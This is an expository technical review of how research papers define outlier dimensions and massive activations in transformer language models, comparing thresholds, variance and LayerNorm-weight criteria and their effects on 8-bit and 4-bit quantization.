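# How studies define outlier dimensions in transformers, and why their conclusions conflict

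## What an outlier definition measures and the choices it makes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, updates those lists layer by layer, and uses the final lists to predict a word. Every list in a model has the same length, which is 768 numbers in BERT-base, a small and widely studied model, and several thousand in larger models. Most of the numbers are small, but a few positions hold far larger ones, and these are often the same positions whatever the text. Researchers call these positions outlier dimensions.

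Studies disagree on what makes a dimension an outlier. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) treats the "outlier" dimensions of one earlier paper and the "rogue" dimensions of another as a single phenomenon, and identifies them by their variance. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between outlier features, massive activations and last-layer outlier dimensions. A finding about outliers under one definition may not hold under another.

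### The hidden state

For a model of width $d$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a table with $T$ rows and $d$ columns. An activation is a single number in that table, written $h_{\ell,t,j}$ for layer $\ell$, token $t$ and dimension $j$. A dimension (some papers say channel or feature) is a whole column, meaning the same $j$ at every token and usually at every layer.

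Each layer adds to the table it receives. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ stands for the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP block, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Nothing in the formula shrinks an old value, so a number that one layer writes into a dimension stays until a later layer cancels it. In the model LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw the largest activations appear in the output of layer 2 and hold nearly the same value until layer 30.

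Transformers also contain normalization steps, which bring each token's vector to a standard size. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, give one formula for the two common kinds:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - c\,\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - c\,\mu)^2$$

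LayerNorm has $c=1$, so it subtracts the mean, and it learns a scale $\gamma_j$ and a bias $\beta_j$ for every dimension. RMSNorm has $c=0$ and no bias. After the division by $\sigma$, the squares of the $d$ values add up to $d$, so no value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 at width 768 and 64 at width 4,096. Only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can raise a value above this limit.

Models differ in where they normalize. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) explains that LayerNorm is the last step of each BERT layer ("post-LN"), so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift the hidden state that the layer passes on. GPT-2 normalizes the input to each block ("pre-LN") and leaves the running sum unnormalized. LLaMA models also use pre-LN, and their sums can grow very large, with Sun and colleagues reporting values above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

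### Why one large value hurts 8-bit arithmetic

Several of the definitions come from work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The simplest 8-bit method, absmax, multiplies every value in a table by 127 divided by the table's largest magnitude and rounds to a whole number, so the largest value sets the step size for all the others. In one LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues tabulate, the largest magnitude is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. The step is 2,622/127, or about 20.6, so everything below 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest value is 10.6, so only about a hundred values stay nonzero. (Real quantizers act on the inputs to matrix multiplications, not on the hidden state itself, but the arithmetic is the same.) Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) point out in *LLM.int8()* that using a separate scale for each token does not solve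 this when the same dimension is large at nearly every token, because each token's row then contains a large value. In their 13-billion-parameter model, plain absmax raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.45 to 19.08. Finer scales together with 16-bit arithmetic for the outlier dimensions brought it back to 12.45.

### Three patterns in a column of numbers

A dimension can be extreme in quite different ways.

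A dimension can spike at a single token. In LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found enormous values in dimensions 2100 and 4743, but only at the first token of the text. Across 100 texts, the larger of the two averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6. Sun and colleagues call these values constant because they change little from one text to another, but within a text the same dimensions vary greatly between tokens.

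A dimension can be large at nearly every token yet vary little between tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) describes this case in general terms and explains its effect on cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two token vectors are. The dimension adds roughly the same amount to every comparison, which makes all tokens look alike without changing which pairs are more alike than others. The paper's most striking real example is dimension 667 in the last layer of XLNet, which has a mean of 180, while the other dimensions average −0.084. XLNet has width 768 and ends its layers with LayerNorm, which limits normalized values to about 28 before scaling and shifting, so a value of 180 must get its size from $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

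A dimension can also have a mean near zero but vary widely from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel note that such a dimension would not make random tokens look alike, but would still drive the differences in similarity between pairs of tokens. Real dimensions often mix these patterns. The rogue dimensions in their study, for example, have both a mean far from zero and a high variance.

A short identity connects size and variation. For the values $x_1,\dots,x_T$ of one dimension, with mean $\bar{x}$,

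$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t^2 = \bar{x}^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2$$

or in words, mean square = mean squared + variance. Take 1,000 tokens. A dimension that stays around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a mean square of 100.25, nearly all of it from the mean. One that swings around zero with a standard deviation of 10 has a mean square of 100, all of it variance. One that holds 316 at a single token and zero elsewhere also comes to about 100, again nearly all variance.

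A measure built on the mean square therefore ranks all three about equally. A variance rule drops the constant dimension and keeps the other two, which can then be separated only by counting how many tokens have large values. If measured by average contribution to cosine similarity, the constant dimension scores high and the other two score almost nothing, because the expected product of two independently drawn values is $\bar{x}^2$, ignoring differences in vector length. He et al. use the uncentred mean square in their measure and report that subtracting the mean made no qualitative difference in their trained models, but the identity does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

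### The choices

The biggest choice is whether to look at weights or activations. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at weights, so their definition doesn't depend on any input text. A dimension qualifies if both its $\gamma_j$ and its $\beta_j$ in the layer's output LayerNorm lie at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. (They relaxed this to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.) Weight outliers and activation outliers often coincide, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes them as aligned along the same dimensions. But He and colleagues trained a model whose normalization had no learned weights and still found extreme dimensions, even though a rule based on LayerNorm weights could not be applied to that model.

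Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, distinguish outlier parameters from hidden-state outlier dimensions. Rudman and colleagues credit their variance rule to Kovaleva and to Puccetti, although both of those papers start from weights. Puccetti and colleagues also require that disabling an outlier dimension be at least five times more damaging (presumably than disabling an ordinary one) to accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This rule excludes harmless dimensions by definition, so it is poorly suited to testing whether outliers matter.

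Researchers who measure activations have to specify which table of activations they use. Sun and colleagues use the residual sum and exclude everything inside $\mathcal{F}_\ell$. Dettmers and colleagues measure the inputs to the attention projections and to the first MLP matrix. In a pre-LN model, most of those inputs come straight from a normalization step. At width 4,096, normalization limits values to 64 before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, so a value could pass Sun and colleagues' cutoff of 100 only if $\gamma$ or $\beta$ raised it. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, measure only the last layer, and most of the outlier dimensions they find there are not outliers in earlier layers. Rudman and colleagues use sentence embeddings, with one vector per sentence.

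"Outlier" can even mean small when the definition is applied to a different table. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quantizes the keys that attention stores for past tokens. The quantization step for a group of values in one channel is the group's range divided by $2^b-1$, where $b$ is the number of bits. If a channel is near 10 at most tokens, a token near zero widens the range and therefore the step. For this reason, the paper counts tokens with unusually small vectors as outliers.

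Definitions also differ in the statistic they use and the threshold they apply to it. Dettmers and colleagues use an absolute cutoff of 6.0, which they chose because quantization damage stopped at that threshold. Sun and colleagues require a magnitude that is above 100 and also about 1,000 times the median of the same hidden state. Rudman and colleagues require a dimension's variance to be at least five times the average. Macocco and colleagues rank the absolute values of all dimensions over all their samples and keep a dimension if its median activation falls in the top 1%. Because every layer has a top 1%, they also check that the selected dimensions are large in absolute terms, and find that they are on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean in every model.

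Papers can also define the term "massive activations" differently. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) takes each dimension's peak over tokens and looks for peaks more than three standard deviations above the mean peak and more than 50 times the mean. Dimension 1188 of the video model Wan2.1–1.3B qualifies with a peak of 45.4, less than half the minimum Sun and colleagues require.

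The order of averaging matters most for kurtosis, a ratio of moments that grows when a few values dominate. He and colleagues first reduce each dimension to its root mean square over tokens and then compute kurtosis across dimensions. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compute kurtosis across dimensions separately for each layer and token. If a dimension spikes at one token out of 1,000, the first procedure shrinks the spike by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, because it averages the spike's square with 999 small ones before taking the root. The second procedure uses the spike's full value at that token, and the kurtosis at the other 999 tokens is unaffected. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports an average over all layers unless it states otherwise, which can hide high kurtosis in a single layer.

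Definitions also differ in how widespread extreme values must be. Sun and colleagues require only one, at one token, while Macocco and colleagues require them on half of all inputs. Dettmers and colleagues use two standards in the same paper. Their analysis requires a dimension to be large in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions, but their quantization algorithm sets aside any dimension with a single value over the threshold in the matrix being processed.

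The last choice, which studies often leave unstated, is which token positions to sample, and especially whether to include the first. Kaul and colleagues found that GPT2-Medium has large values in particular dimensions at all positions, with the most extreme at the first token. In LLaMA2-13B, leaving out the first token would remove every massive activation. Macocco and colleagues in effect leave it out, because they feed the model 100 words at a time and record only the vector at the end of that context. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a case where the result depends on position but not on whether the first token is included. One dimension of Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance of the residual stream, but only at tokens that carry the content of the text. The outlier is absent at the later position where the model settles on a refusal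 or a judgement.

The table lists the rules in the form their papers state them.

| Name and source | What it measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature, Dettmers and colleagues | Activations entering the attention projections and first MLP matrix | Magnitude ≥ 6.0 in ≥ 25% of layers and ≥ 6% of token positions |
| Outlier dimension, Kovaleva and colleagues | $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of the output LayerNorm | Both ≥ 3 standard deviations from the mean in ≥ half of layers |
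| Outlier dimension, Puccetti and colleagues | Same weights, plus accuracy after disabling them | Unusual magnitude across layers and ≥ 5 times more damage on MNLI |
| Rogue dimension, Timkey and van Schijndel | Share of the average cosine similarity between token vectors in one layer | None; ranks dimensions and removes the top 1, 3 or 5 |
| Outlier dimension, Rudman and colleagues | Variance across sentence embeddings | ≥ 5 times the average variance |
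| Outlier dimension, Macocco and colleagues | Median activation in the last layer | Within the top 1% of absolute values |
| Massive activation, Sun and colleagues | One activation in the residual sum | Above 100 and about 1,000 or more times the median |
| Kurtosis, He and colleagues | Root mean square of each dimension over tokens | None; runs from 1 to $d$ |
| Kurtosis, Kaul and colleagues | All dimensions at one layer and token | None; about 3 for a normal distribution |
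| Max-median ratio, He and colleagues | Largest over median magnitude at each token, then usually the mean over tokens | None; starts at 1 |

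## Fixed magnitude thresholds from quantization research

With their cutoff of 6.0, Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier features suddenly spread to every layer of a model at around 6.7 billion parameters. A later group trained models of similar size, applied the same rule and found no outlier features.

### Where 6.0, 25% and 6% come from

An outlier feature has to reach a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 6% is about 123 tokens, so a dimension that spikes only at the first token does not qualify, no matter how large the spike is.

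The 6.0 comes from the quantization algorithm, which splits each matrix multiplication in two ("mixed-precision decomposition"):

$$XW \approx \sum_{j \in O} X_j W_j + S \cdot \sum_{j \notin O} \hat{X}_j \hat{W}_j$$

Here $X_j$ is column $j$ of the inputs and $W_j$ is the matching row of weights. The hats mark 8-bit versions, and $S$ converts the 8-bit result back to the original scale. The set $O$ holds the dimensions that the algorithm multiplies in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues found that perplexity stopped getting worse once $O$ included every dimension with a value of 6.0 or more. In their 125-million-parameter model, 8-bit arithmetic with a separate scale for every row and column raised perplexity from 25.65 to 35.84, and the decomposition brought it back to 25.83. So 6.0 is low enough to include the harmful dimensions. Ordinary dimensions in these models mostly stay between −3.5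 and 3.5, which is some sign of a gap, but 6.0 need not mark a boundary between two kinds of activation.

Dettmers and colleagues chose the two percentages differently, by calibrating them on their smallest model. They had noticed that in large models an outlier appears in most layers or in none, while in small models it appears inconsistently. They set the layer threshold so that exactly one dimension in the smallest model would qualify, and found the 6% threshold for token positions the same way. The next most widespread dimension in that model was large in only one layer, which they report as 2% of layers. (One layer of a 12-layer model would be 8%, so they may have counted each matrix input separately.) They describe the smallest model as having 125 million parameters, but their table lists two outliers for the 125M model and one for the 117M GPT-2, at exactly 25% of layers and 6% of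 positions. They probably calibrated on GPT-2. Either way, the smallest model has a single outlier because they set the thresholds to give that result, so the count is not evidence about small models.

The algorithm ignores both percentages, and a single value above 6.0 is enough to put a dimension in $O$. This looser rule makes sense because keeping a harmless dimension in 16 bits takes only a little extra memory, while missing a harmful one spoils the precision of every row in which it is large. Dettmers and colleagues report at most seven dimensions under either rule, for models up to 13 billion parameters. But a dimension with one large value in one layer would pass the algorithm's test without meeting the paper's definition of an outlier feature, so a count of the dimensions the algorithm sets aside is not a count of outlier features.

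### What the rule found in ten models

Dettmers and colleagues applied the analysis rule to four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, five models that Meta AI trained with its fairseq software, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. The table lists their results in order of perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the quartiles of the most common outlier's values.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Quartiles |
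|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −8, −7, −6 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 6, 7, 8 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −40, −23, −11 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −9, −6, 9 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −11, −9, −7 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −33, −21, −11 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −25, −16, −9 |
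| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −21, −17, −14 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −44, −40, −35 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −63, −58, −45 |

The 6.7B model produces about 150,000 outlier values in a 2,048-token sequence, all in six dimensions. (Elsewhere the paper gives the same figure as the maximum for the 13B model.) A model of this size has 32 layers, so if each layer counts once, six dimensions offer 2,048 × 6 × 32, or about 393,000, places for a large value. On average, then, the six dimensions exceed 6.0 at no more than about 38% of those places. The 100% of layers and 75% of positions in the table must describe the most common outlier, and the other five must be much rarer.

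The quartiles show that one cutoff can catch quite different dimensions. The most common outlier in the 6.7B model is always negative and stays fairly close to −40, while the one in the 762M GPT-2 varies between about −9 and 9. The cutoff applies only to magnitude, so it counts both as outliers. The difference matters for quantization because a method that shifts its range to fit the data can handle a one-sided dimension much better than a method centred on zero. The 13B model had a perplexity of 13.94 under plain 8-bit quantization with a shifted range ("zeropoint"), against 19.08 with absmax, which is centred on zero.

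### How sudden the jump is

In the text of their paper, Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers affected rises from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. (Their table gives the starting values as 62% and 28%.) But the models on either side of this jump come from different families. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, which another group trained with different software. Within the fairseq family, the share of layers affected is 25%, 64%, 52%, 100% and 100% in order of model size, and the last model before the jump has 2.7 billion parameters. The fairseq models alone place the change somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, a much wider interval.

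Dettmers and colleagues also plot the same data against perplexity and describe a gradual, exponential rise as perplexity falls. They conclude that the change is not sudden, that model size is only one of several causes, and that trends in smaller models might be used to predict it. The data in their table only partly support these conclusions. GPT-J and the 6.7B model differ by just half a point in perplexity, so the step from 62% to 100% is as steep as it is against model size. Perplexity does order the models better than size does. The 1.5B GPT-2 has two outlier dimensions and the slightly smaller 1.3B fairseq model has four, which fits their perplexities of 21.0 and 15.9 but not their sizes. That pair is the only exception to a steady rise with size. They call the rise with falling perplexity strictly monotonic, although several models in the table tie.

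The cutoff can by itself create a jump in the share of layers that pass it. Suppose a dimension has values between 5.0 and 5.5 in every layer. No layer passes a cutoff of 6.0, but raising all the values by 20% takes the share from 0% to 100%. With a cutoff of 4.0, every layer would have passed from the start. If the values instead climb evenly with depth from 2 to 8, a third of the layers pass the 6.0 cutoff. Multiplying the values by 1.5 raises the share to two thirds, and multiplying the original values by 3 raises it to 100%. How sudden the change looks depends on how similar the layers are to each other as well as on how fast the activations grow.

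It is unclear how much of the jump in the real models comes from the cutoff. The quartiles in the table never fall below 6 in magnitude, so they probably cover only values that had already passed the cutoff and can't show what GPT-J's most common outlier does in the other 38% of layers. If it stays just under 6.0 there, a slightly lower cutoff would remove much of the jump, but if it looks like an ordinary dimension, the jump would remain. The sizes of the outliers suggest that the cutoff is not the whole explanation. In the fairseq family, the median magnitude rises from 16 at 2.7B to 40 at 6.7B, both far above 6.0. But the smallest fairseq model already has a median of 23, so magnitude doesn't rise steadily with model size.

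Dettmers and colleagues also say that quantization begins to fail at the same point, but their perplexity figures do not fit this claim neatly. With a separate absmax scale for every row and column, 8-bit arithmetic raised perplexity by 40% in the 125M model, 6% at 1.3B, 4% at 2.7B, 6% at 6.7B and 32% at 13B. The 6.7B model had an outlier in every layer, yet its perplexity rose about as much as the 1.3B model's. The jump to 32% came at 13B, where every layer was still affected but the median outlier had grown from 40 to 58.

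### A replication that found no outliers

If size caused outlier features, any model of around 6 billion parameters should have them. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* by training their own models and changing one training choice at a time. They varied weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient behind each update), dropout (the random removal of values during training) and the 16-bit number format (fp16 or bf16, where bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than fp16 with less precision). These variants had 6 billion parameters and trained for up to 75,000 steps. They then trained models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters to completion, using the settings that held up best under quantization: weight decay of 0.1, no dropout, clipping at 1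 and bf16.

They applied the 6.0 rule to 20 random samples of C4 text and required a dimension to qualify across the samples. No dimension qualified in any of the 6B variants or the fully trained models. After writing to Dettmers and colleagues, they repeated the original calibration and found that 4.2 was the lowest cutoff that left exactly one outlier in their smallest model. In a third attempt, they dropped the fixed cutoff and marked any activation more than four standard deviations above the mean of its token.

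The table shows Ahmadian and colleagues' counts and the average percentage change in score over eight tasks after 8-bit quantization. The brackets give the shares of token positions and layers affected. Three of the changes (weight decay 0.01 without clipping, and the two fully trained models) were calculated from the paper's task scores using the same formula.

| Model | Dimensions above 4.2 | Dimensions above 4 standard deviations | Change in score |
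|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, dropout 0.1 | 0 | 2 (44.0%, 40.5%) | +0.31% |
| 6B, dropout 0.4 | 0 | 2 (44.9%, 42.9%) | −0.27% |
| 6B, dropout 0.8 | 0 | 1 (19.2%, 25%) | −0.57% |
| 6B, weight decay 0.1, no clipping | 0 | 2 (28.0%, 39.3%) | −0.09% |
| 6B, weight decay 0.01, no clipping | 0 | 0 | −0.26% |
| 6B, weight decay 0.001, no clipping | 0 | 2 (34.3%, 34.5%) | −1.36% |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.1 | 0 | 2 (33.0%, 36.9%) | +0.32% |
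| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.1 | 0 | 2 (41.1%, 42.9%) | −0.76% |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | +0.77% |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 6 (68.4%, 65.5%) | 8 (66.2%, 64.3%) | −1.73% |
| 410M, fully trained | 1 (25.0%, 26.3%) | 55 (88.2%, 86.2%) | −0.81% |
| 6B, fully trained | 0 | 7 (65.5%, 56%) | −0.64% |

Neither count predicts the damage well. The variant that degraded most, with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, has the most outliers of any 6B model. But the second worst has none above 4.2 and two above four standard deviations, the same as a variant that lost nothing. The 410M model has 55 outlier dimensions by the relative rule and loses less than 1%. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that the counts had no clear relation to sensitivity and turned to other measures, one of which compares the inputs to the attention projection before and after quantization. In an example block,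 the error for the fp16 variant was 6.9 times that of the bf16 variant.

They base their case for training choices on two comparisons. The first is among the 6B variants without clipping, where cutting weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the loss from quantization from 0.09% to 1.36%, and fp16 did worse than bf16 at the same weight decay. The second is between the 52B model and OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size. On three tasks, the 52B model lost only 0.01% after 8-bit quantization, while OPT-66B lost about 42%. The 52B model's average score rose from 77.31 to 77.39, although the paper elsewhere reports a loss of about a quarter of a percent. BLOOM-176B, which its developers trained in bf16, also quantizes more easily than the fp16-trained OPT-175B.

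The 52B result is strong evidence that size alone doesn't make a model hard to quantize. The evidence for each separate training choice is weaker, because most of the differences are small. For example, the 0.76% loss of the fp16 variant with weight decay 0.1 comes mostly from one task with 100 questions, where the score fell from 67 to 64. The two largest losses look more reliable, because both include a drop of at least three points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

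Under the relative rule, these models do have some outliers, despite the claim that they have none. The fully trained 6B model has seven dimensions that stand out from the rest of their token in more than half the layers, though none qualifies at the 4.2 threshold. In the 410M model, 55 dimensions pass the relative test and only one passes 4.2, so the typical standard deviation within a token is probably well below 1. The training recipe removed large absolute values, but some dimensions stayed large relative to the rest of their token. Dettmers and colleagues had also suggested that model size was only one factor among many, so the two papers disagree less about causes than their main findings imply.

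### Rescaling changes the count and leaves the model alone

An absolute cutoff has a more basic problem, which a little algebra brings out. In a pre-LN transformer, a normalization step produces $y_j = \gamma_j z_j + \beta_j$ for each dimension, where $z_j$ is the normalized value, and the next matrix computes $\sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j$. Choose any positive number $c$. Multiply $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ by $c$, and divide column $j$ of the matrix by $c$. Each term becomes

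$$\frac{W_{ij}}{c}\,\left(c\,\gamma_j z_j + c\,\beta_j\right) = W_{ij}\, y_j$$

which is what it was before. The model gives the same output for every input, but the activation that the threshold rule measures is now $c$ times as large.

A dimension that stays at 5.0 at every token in every layer is not an outlier under the rule. Multiplying it by $c = 1.3$ raises it to 6.5, and doing this in a quarter of the layers gives the model an outlier feature. With $c = 0.1$, a dimension at 40 drops to 4 and is no longer counted. Choosing $c$ separately for each dimension can produce almost any number of outliers without changing the function the model computes. The query, key and value matrices all read the same normalized vector, so the matching weights in all three must be divided by $c$. If $c$ is a power of two, the change is exact even in floating-point arithmetic, as long as no number becomes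 too large or too small to store. The trick doesn't work in this form for a post-LN model such as BERT, where the output of the normalization also goes straight into the residual sum.

Training influences the value of $c$. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes large weights, so it favours some equivalent versions of a model over others, and a different setting may favour different ones. This could be part of the reason Ahmadian and colleagues found smaller activations than Dettmers and colleagues. Ahmadian and colleagues also report that all the LayerNorm gains in OPT-6B ($\gamma$ in the formula) are exactly 1.0, and they found no explanation in OPT's paper or code. If OPT's developers had fixed the gains from the start, the model would look just like one whose gains someone had later multiplied into the next matrix.

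Even in quantization, its original purpose, a fixed cutoff can give a higher outlier count when the relative error hasn't changed. If $c = 2$ for all dimensions, every value doubles, including the largest one, which absmax divides by. The quantized integers and the relative error stay the same, but more values exceed 6.0. Scale does affect rounding when $c$ differs between dimensions. Shrinking a single large dimension gives the others a finer step, so two models with the same function can lose different amounts of accuracy in 8 bits.

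A rule based on standard deviations passes this second test, because doubling every value also doubles the standard deviation. But it fails the first, because changing a single dimension changes its position relative to the others.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, observed the gains creating outliers in practice. Dividing each token by its standard deviation added no outlier channels, but multiplying by the learned gains did. When they replaced the gains of those channels with the average gain, the number of outlier channels fell. They left the next matrix unchanged, so their edit, unlike the rescaling above, changed what the model computes.

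Quantization methods use the same freedom deliberately. Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, write it in a general form. For a layer that computes $XW^\top$ and any invertible matrix $P$,

$$XW^\top = (XP)\,(WP^{-\top})^\top$$

If $P$ is diagonal, it rescales each dimension separately, as SmoothQuant does to move magnitude from the activations into the weights. $P$ can also be a rotation, usually a normalized Hadamard matrix. Its entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so it spreads each dimension evenly across all dimensions. At width 4,096, a value of 60 in one dimension contributes only 60/64, or 0.94, in magnitude to each new one. Six such dimensions contribute at most 5.6, and only where all six contributions have the same sign. Narita and Sato show that random sign flips before the rotation make this unlikely.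 A model with six dimensions at ten times the cutoff can therefore end up with very few values above 6.0, or none, and still compute the same function.

### Cutoffs in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly aim at 4-bit quantization, for which a threshold of 6.0 was never suitable. In the scheme that Narita and Sato analyse, the step size for a token is its largest magnitude divided by 127 at 8 bits and by 7 at 4 bits. If the largest value left after removing outliers is 6.0, the step size is 0.047 at 8 bits and 0.86 at 4 bits. Values smaller than half a step round to zero. If activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 2% of them round to zero at 8 bits and a third at 4 bits. Matching the 8-bit step size at 4 bits would require lowering the threshold to 0.33, which most ordinary activations exceed.

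Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSC*, set each layer's outlier threshold at five times the layer's mean absolute activation. They rejected a single threshold for the whole model because activations grow with depth, especially in the later layers. They chose the factor of five by trial, so that most groups of channels would contain an outlier without too many channels qualifying. Each group consists of 16, 32 or 64 neighbouring channels that share a scale in their number format, and their method keeps one channel per group in 16 bits. With groups of 32, up to 3% of all channels stay in 16 bits, compared with about 0.1% for Dettmers and colleagues.

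The method only works if the same channel is the largest at most tokens, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often that happens in Qwen3-8B. Among tokens where a group's largest value passes the threshold, the channel that most often holds that value does so at 60–80% of tokens for the attention inputs and 60–70% for the inputs to the first MLP matrices. The share is only 20–35% for the input to the last MLP matrix, the down-projection, where they use an 8-bit format instead.

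Raman and colleagues count a channel as an outlier if its mean is more than four standard deviations above the average of the whole table and its own standard deviation is below 1/3. They also tried multipliers of two and six, which changed the number of outlier channels, but the number rose after normalization in every case. The first condition is relative, but the second is another fixed number, so it has the same weakness as 6.0 and also excludes some very large dimensions. The most common outlier in the 6.7B fairseq model has quartiles of −44 and −35. If its values were normally distributed, its standard deviation would be about 7, twenty times the limit, though the spread within a single layer may be smaller. Read literally, the first condition would also exclude this dimension, because its mean is negative.

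For values normally distributed around zero, five times the mean absolute value is almost identical to four standard deviations, because the mean absolute value is 0.80 standard deviations. The two thresholds differ once there are outliers. Suppose that six of 4,096 dimensions are at 40 and the rest follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The six large values raise the overall standard deviation to 1.83, which puts the four-standard-deviation threshold at 7.3. They hardly affect the mean absolute value, so the threshold of five times the mean is 4.3. A dimension at 6 would be an outlier for Zhang and colleagues but not under the four-standard-deviation threshold.

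Another option is to fix the number of outliers. *OASIS* (2025) picks the top $k$ activations while the model is running and uses the smallest of them as the threshold. The threshold therefore changes with the input and differs from one computed in advance on a calibration set. A top-$k$ rule is useful for quantization, but it can't be used to determine whether a model has outliers, because it always labels $k$ activations as outliers, even when none are unusually large.

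Several papers describe outliers without a fixed magnitude cutoff. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, reports that the top 1% of channels in BERT-base account for 15% of the squared activation at the embeddings and 55% in layer 11. He also tried clipping the largest values when setting the quantization range, at percentiles between 99 and 99.99. Accuracy on a yes-or-no task stayed near 50.5%, close to chance, compared with 54.3% for plain 8-bit quantization and 89.7% for the original model. These results come from one model and one random seed. *OCGQuant* (2026) reports that the largest activations in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models are several orders of magnitude above the median in most layers.

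*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) measures how hard a matrix is to quantize by the standard deviation of its channel magnitudes. The square of this measure has a correlation of over 0.97 with a layer's quantization error, excluding four inputs with extreme values. Three of the four are inputs to down-projections, where a few tokens have values above 1,000. Dettmers and colleagues had left down-projection inputs out of their analysis because they saw no outlier features there.

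## LayerNorm weights, cosine contribution and variance as criteria for whole dimensions

Studies that use a fixed magnitude threshold first find the individual values that exceed it, then count how many fall in the same dimension. Research on BERT and other small models mostly selects whole dimensions directly, by their LayerNorm weights, their contribution to cosine similarity, or their variance. Later papers often cite these criteria as if they were the same, but each measures something different.

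BERT makes the difference easy to see, because each of its layers ends with LayerNorm. The value at token $t$ in dimension $j$ is $h_{t,j} = \gamma_j z_{t,j} + \beta_j$, where $z_{t,j}$ is the normalized value. Over many tokens, then,

$$\mathrm{mean}_t(h_{t,j}) = \gamma_j\,\bar{z}_j + \beta_j, \qquad \mathrm{var}_t(h_{t,j}) = \gamma_j^2\,\mathrm{var}_t(z_{t,j})$$

The LayerNorm bias $\beta_j$ shifts the mean of dimension $j$ without changing its variance, while the scale $\gamma_j$ multiplies the variance by $\gamma_j^2$. Kovaleva and colleagues test these two weights, Rudman and colleagues test the variance, and Timkey and van Schijndel's ranking by cosine contribution depends on the mean.

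### Extreme LayerNorm weights

Kovaleva and colleagues require an extreme $\gamma$ and an extreme $\beta$ in at least half of the layers, which is six of BERT-base's twelve.

The paper's appendix lists the scale and bias candidates separately. In BERT-base, five dimensions stand out by scale (92, 145, 225, 308 and 381) and two by bias (308 and 381), so the rule selects 308 and 381. BERT-small has four scale candidates and BERT-medium has five, and each has two bias candidates. In all three models, both bias candidates are also scale candidates, so the bias test alone would have given the same result. The bias has no effect on variance.

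The rule is stricter than its cutoff alone. If the scales followed a normal distribution, about two of BERT-base's 768 would lie beyond three standard deviations by chance, and about 35 would lie beyond two, the cutoff the paper uses for RoBERTa. Requiring an extreme bias as well would reduce the 35 to between one and two per layer, if scale and bias were independent. The chance that any dimension would then qualify in six of twelve independent layers is below one in a billion. Real layers are not independent, but the selection clearly depends more on requiring the same position in many layers than on the number of standard deviations.

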